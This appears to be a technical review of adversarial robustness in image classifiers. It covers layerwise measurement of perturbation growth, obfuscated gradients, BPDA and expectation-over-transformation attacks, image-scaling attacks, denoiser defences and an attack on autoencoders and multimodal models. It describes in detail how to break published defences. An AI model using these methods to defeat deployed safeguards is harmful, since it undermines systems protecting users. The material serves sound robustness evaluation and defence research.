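| Data and networks | Attacked inputs over a bound | Share held by the largest Aₖ | Where the largest Aₖ most often occurred |
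|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNets | 97.50%, 89.78% | 89.91%, 75.84% | final representation to class scores |
| CIFAR-10, VGGs | 95.82%, 96.79% | 67.01%, 62.71% | final representation to class scores |
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 83.46%, 84.14% | 59.80%, 50.83% | third to fourth residual group |
| CIFAR-100, VGGs | 82.26%, 83.94% | 79.61%, 77.57% | fourth to fifth convolutional group |
| ImageNet, ResNets | 84.56%, 86.22% | 75.69%, 71.36% | third to fourth residual group |
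| ImageNet, VGGs | 84.09%, 81.58% | 53.23%, 78.44% | input to first convolutional group |

The gap between 3.57% and 87.51% is large, and it appears in all 12 combinations. However, every Aₖ stayed within its bound for 0.06% of PGD inputs, 6.09% of fast-gradient inputs, 20.25% of AutoAttack inputs and 23.57% of Carlini–Wagner inputs. These figures cover all the inputs the attacks generated, so some of those within bounds may be failed attacks.

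The 70.17% is harder to interpret, partly because squaring makes growth look more concentrated. Suppose one of eight transitions enlarges the change per number fourfold and the other seven leave it unchanged. The large one accounts for 4/11 of the unsquared sum, or 36%, but 16/23 of the squared sum, or 70%. The summary also gives this share only for attacked inputs, so we can't tell whether growth under harmless changes is less concentrated.

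The number of classes may also affect where the largest ratio occurs. In a standard ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, the final representation has 512 numbers. If the last layer had a gain of 1, its Aₖ would be 51 with ten classes, 5.1 with 100 and 0.51 with 1,000. The largest ratio occurs at the last layer in the CIFAR-10 ResNets and at a different layer in the others. The width correction could account for some of this difference, even if the last layers treated perturbations in the same way.

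### Choosing the harmless changes

Crops and flips are not ideal for comparison with a small perturbation. Flipping a photograph changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so growth is measured from a large initial difference. The flip also moves features to the other side of the image, so subtracting position by position shows a change even when the network has found the same features. Much of that difference disappears once a later stage pools over positions. Many classifiers are also trained on crops and flips, which teaches them to ignore both.

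Comparing δ with random noise of the same norm shows how much of the growth comes from the attacker's choice of direction. Their effects can also change differently from layer to layer, which a single bound for the whole network would miss. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity (2019)* reports that sensitivity rises layer by layer under attack, while Gaussian noise seems to affect mainly the early layers.

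But noise alone is too narrow a reference for ordinary use. Yun and colleagues combined the largest Aₖ with a measure of how stable the output is, and set a threshold that should flag 5% of harmless inputs. When they set it using only noise, it flagged 65.60% of crops and 54.25% of flips. When they set it using noise, crops and flips together, it flagged between 4.26% and 5.61% of each.

### Rescaling a layer without changing the network

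Take the worked example again, and suppose that its layers are followed by ReLUs. Multiply all the weights and biases of layer 1 by 10, and divide the weights of layer 2 by 10, leaving the biases of layer 2 alone. A ReLU preserves positive scaling, since ReLU(10a) = 10 · ReLU(a). Layer 2 therefore receives numbers ten times as large, multiplies them by weights a tenth as large, and produces exactly what it did before. The network gives the same answer to every input, clean or attacked, but its profile looks quite different:

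| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference at layer 1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Relative difference at layer 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Gain of layer 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Gain of layer 2 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Gain of both layers together | 6 | 6 |
| Share of the Aₖ sum held by the largest | 66% | 99.8% |

Layer 2 now appears to attenuate the perturbation, and a very large shift at layer 1 appears to account for nearly all of the growth. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets (2017)* used the same transformation to challenge measures of how flat a trained network's loss is. The problem matters even when nobody rescales a network on purpose, because many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the scale of a hidden layer partly reflects how training happened to go.

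Rescaling affects only some of the results from the study of 12 classifiers. Rescaling a layer by c multiplies the Aₖ leading into it by c² for harmless and attacked inputs alike, so the bound changes by the same factor. Apart from the effect of the small constant, the same inputs exceed their bounds as before, and the comparison between 3.57% and 87.51% still holds. The 70.17% figure does depend on scaling, because it adds up ratios from different layers without reference to their bounds.

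Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the relative difference, but rescaling a single unit can. *Path-conditioned training (2026)* defines rescaling a unit as multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Suppose two units both have a clean activation of 1, and an attack raises the first by 0.5, so the relative difference is 35%. Scaling the first unit up tenfold changes the relative difference to 50%, and scaling the unit down tenfold changes it to 5%.

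*Causal Mechanism Reduction (2026)* proves that rescaling can also arbitrarily reorder rankings of units by variance, and that multiplying each unit's variance by the squared norm of its outgoing weights fixes this. Dividing each unit's change by its standard deviation over clean images works too, because the scaling factor multiplies both and cancels.

Rescaling individual units also changes the product of layer norms, although rescaling a whole layer does not. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias (2026)* proves that for every ReLU network, another ReLU network computes the same function with an arbitrarily large product. For a small digit classifier, a search over rescalings lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 without changing the function.

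### Where the units change

A change of 0.1 means something different in pixels, hidden activations, fitted parameters and class scores, so a sudden rise or fall at the boundary between two modules may simply be a change of units. In the pipeline that Shor and colleagues study, for example, the mean absolute difference drops sharply between the last layer of the fitting stage and the first layer of the classifier, but that drop alone can't show that the perturbation has faded.

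For half of the 12 classifiers above, the largest Aₖ most often occurred either where pixels become features or where features become class scores, so the same caution applies to them. A benign reference helps because harmless perturbations undergo the same change of units at those boundaries.

Comparing models is even harder. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness (2018)* describes feature noise as easy to see but difficult to compare between networks with different architectures or training. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with language models in *MechAudit-40*. Their perturbations were changes to the text, the stored data or the model itself. They measured relative and cosine differences on 100,000 matched pairs of clean and attacked runs, in five models with 25 to 49 recorded layers. They aligned the models by expressing each layer's position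 as a fraction of total depth, but the layer with the highest raw peak in one architecture was still not a reliable guide to another.

### Averages and the choice of attack

An average profile may not describe any actual input. Shor and colleagues found that successful attacks had about three times the average amplification of failed ones. If a fifth of attacks succeed and produce a change of 3, while the rest fail and produce a change of 1, the average is 1.4, which matches neither group. The average would also change with the success rate, even if the change within each group stayed the same.

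The profiles that Yoon and colleagues published mix successful and failed attacks in very different proportions. They computed their attacks on a separate network, and the mildest one left their 50-layer ResNet with 98.9% accuracy on the attacked images, so its profile almost entirely reflects failed attacks. A stronger version of the same attack left 33.8% accuracy. If the failures were discarded, the remaining inputs might be ones that were easy to flip. Guo and colleagues kept failed attempts in their data for this reason. In their five models, between 18.3% and 48.7% of the eligible attempts succeeded.

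The measured growth also depends on the attack method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition (2025)* counts how many learned features are active in each part of a ResNet-18. In the early layers, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD both raised the count by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In the last group of layers, the factor was 1.02 for FGSM and 2.8 for PGD. Testing only FGSM could therefore suggest that the effect fades with depth.

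One likely reason for such differences is that some attacks keep raising the loss after the label has changed, while others stop soon after crossing the boundary between classes. Continuing the attack changes the late layers more but does no further damage to the answer. Across layers, too, a larger change does not always mean more damage. *PASA-KV (2026)* found correlations of only 0.316 and 0.528 between attack strength and the change in two kinds of activation across 30 layers of a model that generates actions from images.

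### What t-SNE plots leave out

Papers often illustrate the effect of an attack with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. It tries to keep close neighbours together, but the plot does not measure distance. Shor and colleagues, for instance, use t-SNE to show clean and attacked representations in separate panels and point to how well the classes stay apart.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data sets with strongly and barely separated clusters can have the same t-SNE plots. Multiplying all distances by a constant, or adding the same number to every squared distance, doesn't change the t-SNE result. Suppose squared distances are 1 within a class and 9 between classes, so that the classes are three times as far apart as their members. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances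 become 31.64 and 31.76. The classes are now barely separated, but the plot can stay the same.

t-SNE provably cannot draw one point as extremely far from all the others. In experiments, it often placed distant outliers inside the main clusters. An attacked representation that had moved far could therefore appear among the clean ones.

### A measurement protocol

The following steps deal with these problems at little extra cost:

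1. List the stages and their widths, and record every layer at the same point, such as just after the ReLU. Check that two runs of the clean input give the same activations.
2. Use a one-step attack, a strong iterative attack and an attack that needs no gradients, and draw a separate profile for each. State the norm and the budget. If a stage may obfuscate gradients, add an adaptive attack.
3. Leave out images that the model already misclassifies. Report successful and failed attacks separately, with the number of inputs, the median and the spread for each group.
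4. Divide each unit's change by that unit's standard deviation over clean images, and take the root mean square over the layer. Units that never vary have to be left out. This cancels the rescaling of layers and of single units. It also gives every stage a common unit, in which 1 means a change as large as the ordinary variation between images.
5. Give the raw gain next to this standardised measure. If they disagree about a stage, check whether its width or scale is responsible before calling it an amplifier.
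6. Build a reference for every stage from random noise with the same norm as δ, and a second one from the harmless changes expected in use. Set the bounds on one group of images and test them on another.
7. To compare models, divide the growth under attack by the growth under noise in each model, and line the layers up by relative depth.
8. Compute distances in the full representation. A useful one is how far the attack moved an image, divided by the distance from the clean image to the nearest clean image of another class. A t-SNE plot can accompany the numbers as an illustration.

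## When a stage removes a perturbation and when it only hides the way to one

When an attack causes only a small change in a stage's output, the stage may shrink every allowed perturbation, or the attack may have missed one that gets through. Only the first case protects the model from a better attack.

### How stages shrink a change

A projection keeps some directions of its input and discards the rest. If a stage keeps 300 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, a random perturbation retains about √(300/3,072), or 31%, of its length. An attacker who knows which directions survive can put the whole perturbation in them, and the projection then removes none of it. A projection therefore helps against attacks only if it discards directions the head is sensitive to.

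Averaging has a similar weakness. It shrinks independent random changes in n numbers by a factor of √n, but a change that is the same in all n numbers passes through in full. A low-pass filter, which is a weighted average over neighbouring pixels, therefore largely cancels a pattern that alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel but barely changes one that brightens a whole patch by 8.

Removing part of a perturbation can make the rest more harmful. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two perturbations to an image: a low-frequency one that causes a misclassification and a high-frequency one that masks it. Resizing or JPEG compression removes the high-frequency perturbation but leaves the low-frequency one. Against robust models, the images passed as harmless more than 84% of the time before such preprocessing, and fooled the classifier up to 96.3% of the time after it, on average.

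Saturation can also shrink a change. A sigmoid unit maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Changing its input by 0.1 moves the output by about 0.025 when the input is near 0, but by less than 0.001 when it is near 5. A large enough change, however, can move the input back into the range where the unit responds strongly. Liao and colleagues list networks of saturated units among the defences that only make white-box attacks harder to construct.

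Rounding is flat except for sudden jumps. Suppose a stage rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Moving one value from 126 to 130 has no effect, since both round to 128. Moving another from 134 to 138 changes the output from 128 to 144, so a change of 4 levels becomes 16. The derivative is zero at both starting values, so a gradient attack leaves both pixels unchanged, even though rounding would make this change to the second pixel four times as large.

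### Resizing an image

Classifiers usually accept images of one size, so most pipelines resize the image first. If the image is 896 × 896 pixels and the classifier accepts 224 × 224, each 4 × 4 block becomes one pixel. The resizing stage could keep one pixel from each block and ignore the other 15, or it could average all 16.

Suppose the attacker changes only the pixels that the first method keeps, each by 8 levels. The root-mean-square change over the large image is √(8²/16) = 2 levels. If the pipeline keeps one pixel per block, every pixel in the small image changes by 8 levels, so the root-mean-square change is four times that of the large image. If it averages each block instead, every pixel changes by 8/16 = 0.5 levels, a quarter of the large image's root-mean-square change. The table gives the ratio of the small image's root-mean-square change to the large image's for other perturbations.

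| Perturbation of the large image | Keep one pixel per block | Average each block |
|---|---|---|
| Only the kept pixels | × 4 | ÷ 4 |
| Every pixel by the same amount, with random signs | × 1 | ÷ 4 |
| Every pixel in a block by the same amount and sign | × 1 | × 1 |
| Only the 15 ignored pixels, by the same amount and sign | 0 | × 0.97 |

By this measure, averaging never enlarges a change, and it doesn't shrink one that moves all the pixels in a block by the same amount. Such an attack needs the same change per pixel as an attack on the small image. If the downscaling keeps one pixel per block instead of averaging, the attack needs only a quarter as much change. That advantage disappears under an L∞ budget, because the attacker can change the other 15 pixels by the same amount without using more of the budget.

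Real resizing functions lie between these extremes. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) show in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that the share of pixels that affect the output is at most (σ/β)², where β is the factor by which each side shrinks and σ is the width in pixels of the window over which the function takes its weighted average. In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow they examined, bilinear resizing used a σ of 2 whatever the value of β, so when β was 4, at most a quarter of the pixels affected the output. Pillow widened the window as β increased for every method except nearest-neighbour. Area resizing, which takes a plain average over each block, used every pixel in all three libraries.

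Attackers first used the ignored pixels to hide whole pictures. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) describes large images that turn into different pictures when resized, and reports that they fooled image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent. Quiring and colleagues tested such images on 36 people, who missed most of the hidden pictures at resizing ratios above 5 when the target was OpenCV or TensorFlow, but always noticed them when the target was Pillow's bilinear or bicubic resizing.

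An ordinary adversarial perturbation needs much smaller changes than a hidden picture does. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, attacked a face classifier through OpenCV's bilinear resizing, using only the labels the classifier returned. At ratios of 3 and 5, this function samples exactly at pixel centres and so keeps one pixel per block. By the reasoning above, the attacker should need a root-mean-square change 3 or 5 times smaller than in an attack on the small image. With 10,000 queries, the perturbation, corrected for image size, measured 5.26 for an attack on the small image, 1.73 at a ratio of 3 (3.0 times smaller) and 1.03 at a ratio of 5 (5.1 times smaller).

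The attack had to target the pixels that the resizing keeps to get this benefit. On ImageNet at a ratio of 3, the perturbation size was 1.78 for the small image. Running the same attack on the whole pipeline lowered it only to 1.42, because the attack spread its trial noise over pixels that the resizing ignores. Steering the noise towards the kept pixels lowered it to 0.45.

### Denoisers and the error amplification effect

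A trained denoiser can learn to remove patterns that a fixed filter would miss. Liao and colleagues trained one to minimize pixel error, but it failed under strong attacks because later layers amplified the small perturbation that remained, which they call the error amplification effect.

The direction of the change a denoiser leaves behind may matter more than its size. Suppose the perturbation is (1, 4) and the later layers multiply the first number by 9 and leave the second alone. Without a denoiser, the change grows from a length of 4.12 to 9.85. A denoiser that removes the second number leaves (1, 0), which is 24% of the original length. The later layers turn this into (9, 0), which is 91% of the length without the denoiser. Training on pixel distance rewards the denoiser more for removing the 4 than the 1, even though the 1 causes nearly all of the final change.

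Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser to minimise

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖,

where x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised one and f gives the activations at a late layer of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. One version compared the outputs of the last convolutional layer and another compared the class scores. A third used the ordinary classification loss, which also needs the true label. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and on attacked ones with budgets of 4 and 16 levels.

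| What the denoiser learned to match | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Last convolutional features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Class scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| True label | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

A system built on the feature-trained version won a 2017 defence competition with 107 teams. Unexpectedly, the pixel-trained denoiser subtracted only part of the adversarial pattern, while the score-trained one subtracted more than the full pattern and added further changes. Liao and colleagues concluded that the score-trained denoiser partly protects the classifier by adding a favourable perturbation. The denoiser learned this counter-perturbation from a particular set of attacks, so there was little reason to expect it to work against others.

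Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that even the images they labelled "white-box" came from attacks on the classifier without the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran standard PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. With a budget of only 4 levels, they reduced accuracy to 0% and could force the classifier to output any class they chose in 100% of cases. PGD needed no modification, so the gradients were usable, and the denoiser had neither removed the harmful perturbations nor hidden them.

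Sivamani (2019) later repeated the mistake in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*. Sivamani trained a denoiser using the features of a second network, VGG-16, and reported 38.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a PGD attacker unaware of the denoiser. Sivamani argued that the extra network makes an end-to-end attack very difficult. But the pipeline uses VGG-16 only during training, so an attacker can follow the gradient through just the denoiser and the classifier. A denoiser's architecture also doesn't guarantee that it will shrink a perturbation. *Amplification trojan network* (2023) puts a similar small network in front of a classifier and trains it to enlarge the effect of adversarial noise.

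### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because a stage's output changes in jumps or has numerical errors. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the stage makes random choices. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, where the backward pass multiplies so many derivatives that the result is too small or too large to use.

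"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions each paper had set. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their reported results.

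The table lists some of the seven, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255 throughout.

| Added stage | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

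Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel either has no effect or flips a digit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. In the same study, adversarial training alone left 47% accuracy under attack, and adding the encoding made the network less robust. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

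Random resizing and padding defeat an attack that computes its gradient for a single random choice, because the pipeline makes a new choice when it receives the attacked image. The defence's creators had called an attack that accounts for many choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several random draws at each step and so finds a perturbation that works for most of them. For another defence, which randomly switches off units inside the network, averaging over ten draws was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%.

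### A true stage forwards and a substitute backwards

Averaging doesn't help if every gradient is zero. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA:

1. Run the whole pipeline forwards with the real stage in place, and compute the loss.
2. On the way back, use the derivative of a smooth function that resembles the stage in place of the stage's own derivative.
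3. Move the image, project it back into the budget, and start again with the real stage.

An attack can change a pixel value of 131 by up to 8 levels before the rounding stage described earlier, and the classifier's loss rises with the rounded value. Ordinary PGD gets a derivative of zero from the rounding and leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA computes the gradient as if rounding left the value unchanged, so the derivative is 1 and the classifier's gradient reaches the pixel. With steps of 2 levels, the pixel value moves to 133, 135 and 137. The rounded value stays at 128 for the first two steps and jumps to 144 on the third.

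The identity function is a natural substitute in the backward pass when a stage's output stays close to its input, as with denoising or JPEG compression. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step of the encoding with a ramp. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. The real stage has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another, because it was searching for perturbations that fool a different pipeline.

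Athalye and Carlini used BPDA against Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% with a perturbation budget of 4 levels. The feature-guided denoiser's accuracy had also fallen to 0% with the same budget, but without BPDA, so the two defences failed for different reasons.

A stage can look far more robust than it is if the attacker estimates gradients with a poor substitute for it. One defence that Quiring and colleagues proposed against hidden pictures replaces each pixel that the resizing will read with the median of its surroundings. A median ignores extreme values. For the values 1, 2 and 3, increasing the 2 raises the median only until it reaches 3. When Gao and colleagues attacked through this filter on ImageNet with 10,000 queries, they needed a perturbation of 6.01, against 1.78 on the small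 image alone. They then estimated gradients with a trimmed, weighted average in place of the median, which spread the change over several pixels. The perturbation fell to 1.24, below the 1.78 for the small image, so resizing still helped the attacker a little. Gao and colleagues say that an identity substitute couldn't have exploited the resizing.

The median filter had passed its original tests because hiding a whole picture requires large shifts in the median, whereas an adversarial perturbation needs only small ones. Quiring and colleagues also proposed a filter that picks a random pixel from the surroundings. Averaged over its random choices, the filter and the resizing together act as a uniform average, so no pixel has extra influence. Gao and colleagues could not regain the advantage that resizing had given the attacker, even with white-box PGD. The random filter seems to have removed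 the weakness that resizing added, though the classifier's own weakness remains.

### Stages that contain an optimisation loop

Some stages run an optimisation for every image. PixelDefend searches for a more probable image near the input, and Defense-GAN searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce. The fitting procedure that Shor and colleagues study also works this way. Differentiating through such a stage means multiplying the derivatives of all its steps. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks a small change to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 13,800 times.

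A vanishing gradient of this kind can be accurate. If every step shrinks all changes by a tenth, the perturbation is gone by the end. But many loops have more than one possible end point. Suppose a loop moves a number to 0 if it starts below 0.5 and to 1 if it starts above. At 0.45 the derivative of the result is practically zero, and a change of 0.01 fades away, but an increase of 0.06 moves the end point from 0 to 1. The loop therefore attenuates the perturbation if the attacker is limited to changes of 0.01, but if the limit is 0.06, the same gradient hides an amplification of almost 17 times.

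Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with BPDA, which avoids differentiating through the loop. They also describe a way to search only among inputs that the loop, g, leaves unchanged. The attacker chooses a function h so that g(h(z)) = h(z), writes the image as x = h(z), and follows the gradient with respect to z. The backward pass can skip g because g doesn't change h(z).

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" shows that images produced by Defense-GAN's own generator can be adversarial. A perfect version of the defence would return these images unchanged and so offer no protection against them. The real defence only approximates the closest image its generator can produce, and its errors made this attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the handwritten digits. The other 55% might be safe, or a better attack might succeed on them.

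### Ill-conditioned autoencoders

Gradients can also fade in networks that were not designed as a defence. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies autoencoders, which compress an image into a representation and rebuild the image from it. Autoencoders don't output a label that an attacker could change, so the attacker tries to make the rebuilt image as different as possible from the one the clean input produces.

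One explanation for weak attacks is ill-conditioned layers, whose largest singular value is many times their smallest. A layer with singular values of 10 and 0.001 has a condition number of 10,000. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix, so a gradient along the weak direction comes back 10,000 times smaller than one along the strong direction. For very small changes, this gradient is accurate, because the layer also shrinks changes along the weak direction on the forward pass. To show that the weak gradients are hiding a stronger attack, one has to find a more damaging perturbation within the same budget.

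Their attack, called ALMA in an earlier version and now GRILL, treats every boundary between two layers as a possible split between encoder and decoder. If δₖ is the distance between the clean and attacked activations after layer k, and δ* is the distance between the two outputs, the attacker maximises

δ* · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁)

for a network of n layers. By the product rule, the gradient is

(δ₁ + … + δₙ₋₁) · ∇δ* + δ* · (∇δ₁ + … + ∇δₙ₋₁).

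If the gradient of the output distance almost disappears, the second term still gives the attacker a direction. Suppose that along one input, ∇δ* is 0.0001 and the layer gradients add up to 0.3, while δ* is 2 and the layer distances add up to 5. The slope is 0.0001 for a plain attack on the output and 0.0005 + 0.6, or about 0.6, for GRILL. One can also give less weight to splits next to ill-conditioned layers. The current version uses equal weights by default, but weights based on condition numbers helped on badly conditioned models in a side experiment.

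The main experiments looked for one perturbation per model that works on many images. On NVAE, an autoencoder with near-zero singular values in many layers, GRILL distorted the output 38% to 57% more than the earlier attacks did. On DiffAE, where one encoder layer is badly conditioned, it distorted the output 14% to 16% more. On two better-conditioned models, the attacks differed little. When a defence adjusted the representation before decoding and both attackers knew about it, GRILL's advantage on NVAE reached 102%.

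This pattern fits the explanation, with some gaps. GRILL also gained up to 12.7% on TC-VAE, a model without severe ill-conditioning, so part of the benefit must have another source. For NVAE and DiffAE, the comparison covered only attacks on the encoder, because running the decoder repeatedly took too much computation. GRILL's advantage is therefore best supported against attacks on the final representation, and it may or may not beat a direct attack on the output of those two models. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also show that GRILL's gradients are larger and less concentrated around zero. Their larger size is weak evidence, since multiplying any loss by a large number also enlarges its gradients, but such scaling does not explain the change in the shape of the distribution as easily.

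The GRILL experiments also included two models that take images and text, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With very small budgets, GRILL distorted the models' descriptions of photographs more than existing attacks did. At larger budgets, the other attacks caught up.

### Telling removal from hiding

A single harmful perturbation within the budget proves that a stage does not remove them all, but failed attacks, however many, do not prove that it does, because a better attack might succeed. For simple stages, researchers can instead calculate the largest possible gain. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks, for example, has a maximum L2 gain of 1/4 for every image and every attacker. For trained stages and optimisation loops, such bounds are rarely tight enough to help, so researchers rely on tests that might reveal when an attack has missed a harmful perturbation.

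An attack's success rate should rise with the perturbation budget and eventually reach 100%. A large enough budget lets the attack turn every image the same grey, so the classifier gives them all the same label, which is right for at most 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. If accuracy is still 30% at that budget, the attack has failed, and its results at 8/255 are suspect too.

**More steps and restarts.** If more steps improve an attack, the earlier run stopped too soon. Restarts from random points help when the search gets stuck. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success on an image, the chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds is 88%. Athalye and colleagues also treat a one-step attack beating an iterative one as a warning sign, since the iterative attack has probably got stuck.

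**Gradient-free attacks.** A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a black-box attack should never do better. If Square Attack or another gradient-free search breaks images that PGD could not, the gradients were misleading. A failed gradient-free attack doesn't show that the gradients were reliable, because these attacks are often weak. Some, including the label-only attack that struggled with the median filter, estimate gradients from the model's outputs, so flat regions slow them down too.

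Random sampling is the crudest version. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget on each image that gradient attacks failed to break. If none of them is harmful, harmful perturbations probably fill less than 0.003% of the allowed region. In thousands of dimensions, a fraction that small can still contain many harmful perturbations, so the test is informative only if it finds one.

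In a transferred attack, the attacker builds perturbations on a similar model without the suspect stage and tries them on the full pipeline. This kind of attack showed that thermometer encoding hid effective perturbations from the white-box attack. In the defence's own evaluation, perturbations from an adversarially trained network without the encoding cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, cut it only to 80%.

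BPDA tests whether a stage obfuscates gradients by replacing the stage's derivative with that of a smooth substitute in the backward pass. If accuracy under attack then falls sharply, the stage was obfuscating gradients. If it doesn't, the substitute may have been a bad one, so several are worth trying. If the stage is random, the gradients also need to be averaged over its randomness.

Athalye and colleagues recommend combining the attacks image by image, counting an image as safe only if it survives all of them. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, the measured robust accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 0% against the two combined.

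## A measured case: classifying images by the parameters of a network fitted to them

An implicit neural representation is a small neural network that stores one image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's brightness or colour, so running it on every coordinate reproduces the image. Some classifiers take the parameters of this fitted network as input instead of the pixels. Each image needs its own optimisation run, and this kind of loop can shrink a perturbation, hide it from gradients, or both. Shor and colleagues attacked such pipelines in several ways and first concluded that the fitting makes the classifier inherently more robust. In a revised version of the paper, published in 2026, they name gradient obfuscation as a major reason for the apparent robustness.

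### From image to modulation vector

Shor and colleagues trained one ten-layer network on the whole training set, using sine functions where most networks use ReLUs. A short list of numbers, the modulation vector v, then adapts this shared network to each image. They tested MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each image has 784 pixels and each vector has 512 numbers. With the shared weights frozen, the fitting looks for

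v*(x) = the v that minimises Σₚ (f(p; v) − x(p))²,

where p runs over the pixel coordinates, x(p) is the true brightness at p and f(p; v) is the brightness that the network draws there. The pipeline takes ten gradient steps towards this minimum and hands the resulting vector to the classifier. Ten steps may stop well short of the minimum.

A made-up case with a single pixel gives a feel for what the loop does to a perturbation. Suppose the network draws the brightness s·v, and the fitting starts at v = 0 and minimises ½(sv − x)² in steps of size η. After T steps,

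v = x · (1 − (1 − ηs²)^T) / s.

With ten steps of size 0.01, the factor multiplying x is about 0.20 for s = 3 and 0.01 for s = 0.1. The same factor applies to the clean brightness and the perturbation. If x = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and s = 3, the clean v is 0.10 and the attack changes it by 0.01. This change is a fifth of the change in the pixel, but it is still a tenth of the clean value, so the loop has not reduced the perturbation relative to the clean signal.

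When an image has many pixels, the fitting can really attenuate a perturbation, shrinking it more than the picture, if the perturbation consists of patterns that the network is slow to fit. An attacker with good gradients would instead use patterns that the network fits quickly.

### Five ways to get a gradient through the fitting

The attacker knows the shared network, the fitting procedure and the classifier, and can change each pixel by up to ε. Each of the five attacks runs PGD for up to 100 iterations. They differ in how they work out the effect of a pixel on the fitted vector:

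- Full PGD differentiates through all ten fitting steps, which gives the exact gradient of the pipeline.
- TMO (truncated modulation optimisation) cuts the fitting short after five steps and differentiates through those.
- BOTTOM runs the whole fitting in segments of five steps and sends the gradient back through one segment at a time.
- ICOP starts the fitting from the vector of the clean image, which should already be close to the vector of the attacked one.
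- Implicit differentiation ignores the steps and uses a property of the end point.

At a minimum of the fitting loss ℓ, its gradient with respect to v is zero, and it has to stay zero when the image changes a little. This gives

dv*/dx = −(∂²ℓ/∂v²)⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂v∂x.

The formula saves memory because the attacker doesn't have to store the fitting steps, but it can be badly wrong if the fitting stops early. In the one-pixel case with s = 0.1, a finished fitting would give v = x/s and a derivative of 10, but ten steps give a derivative of only 0.01. The attack would then focus on a pattern that the real pipeline barely fits. Shor and colleagues used a different optimiser, L-BFGS, with up to 20 iterations per fit, and still found their attack sensitive to how close the fitting came to a minimum.

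### Accuracy under the five attacks

Without an attack, the pipeline classified 97.6% of MNIST images and 89.1% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly. The table gives the percentage still correct under each attack.

| Data and budget | Full PGD | TMO | BOTTOM | ICOP | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4/256 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 96.5 | 95.7 |
| MNIST, 8/256 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 94.6 |
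| MNIST, 16/256 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 96.1 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, 32/256 | 80.3 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 95.7 | 91.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4/256 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 89.1 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8/256 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 89.0 | 79.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16/256 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 89.0 | 74.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32/256 | 48.0 | 37.0 | 34.1 | 84.8 | 69.0 |

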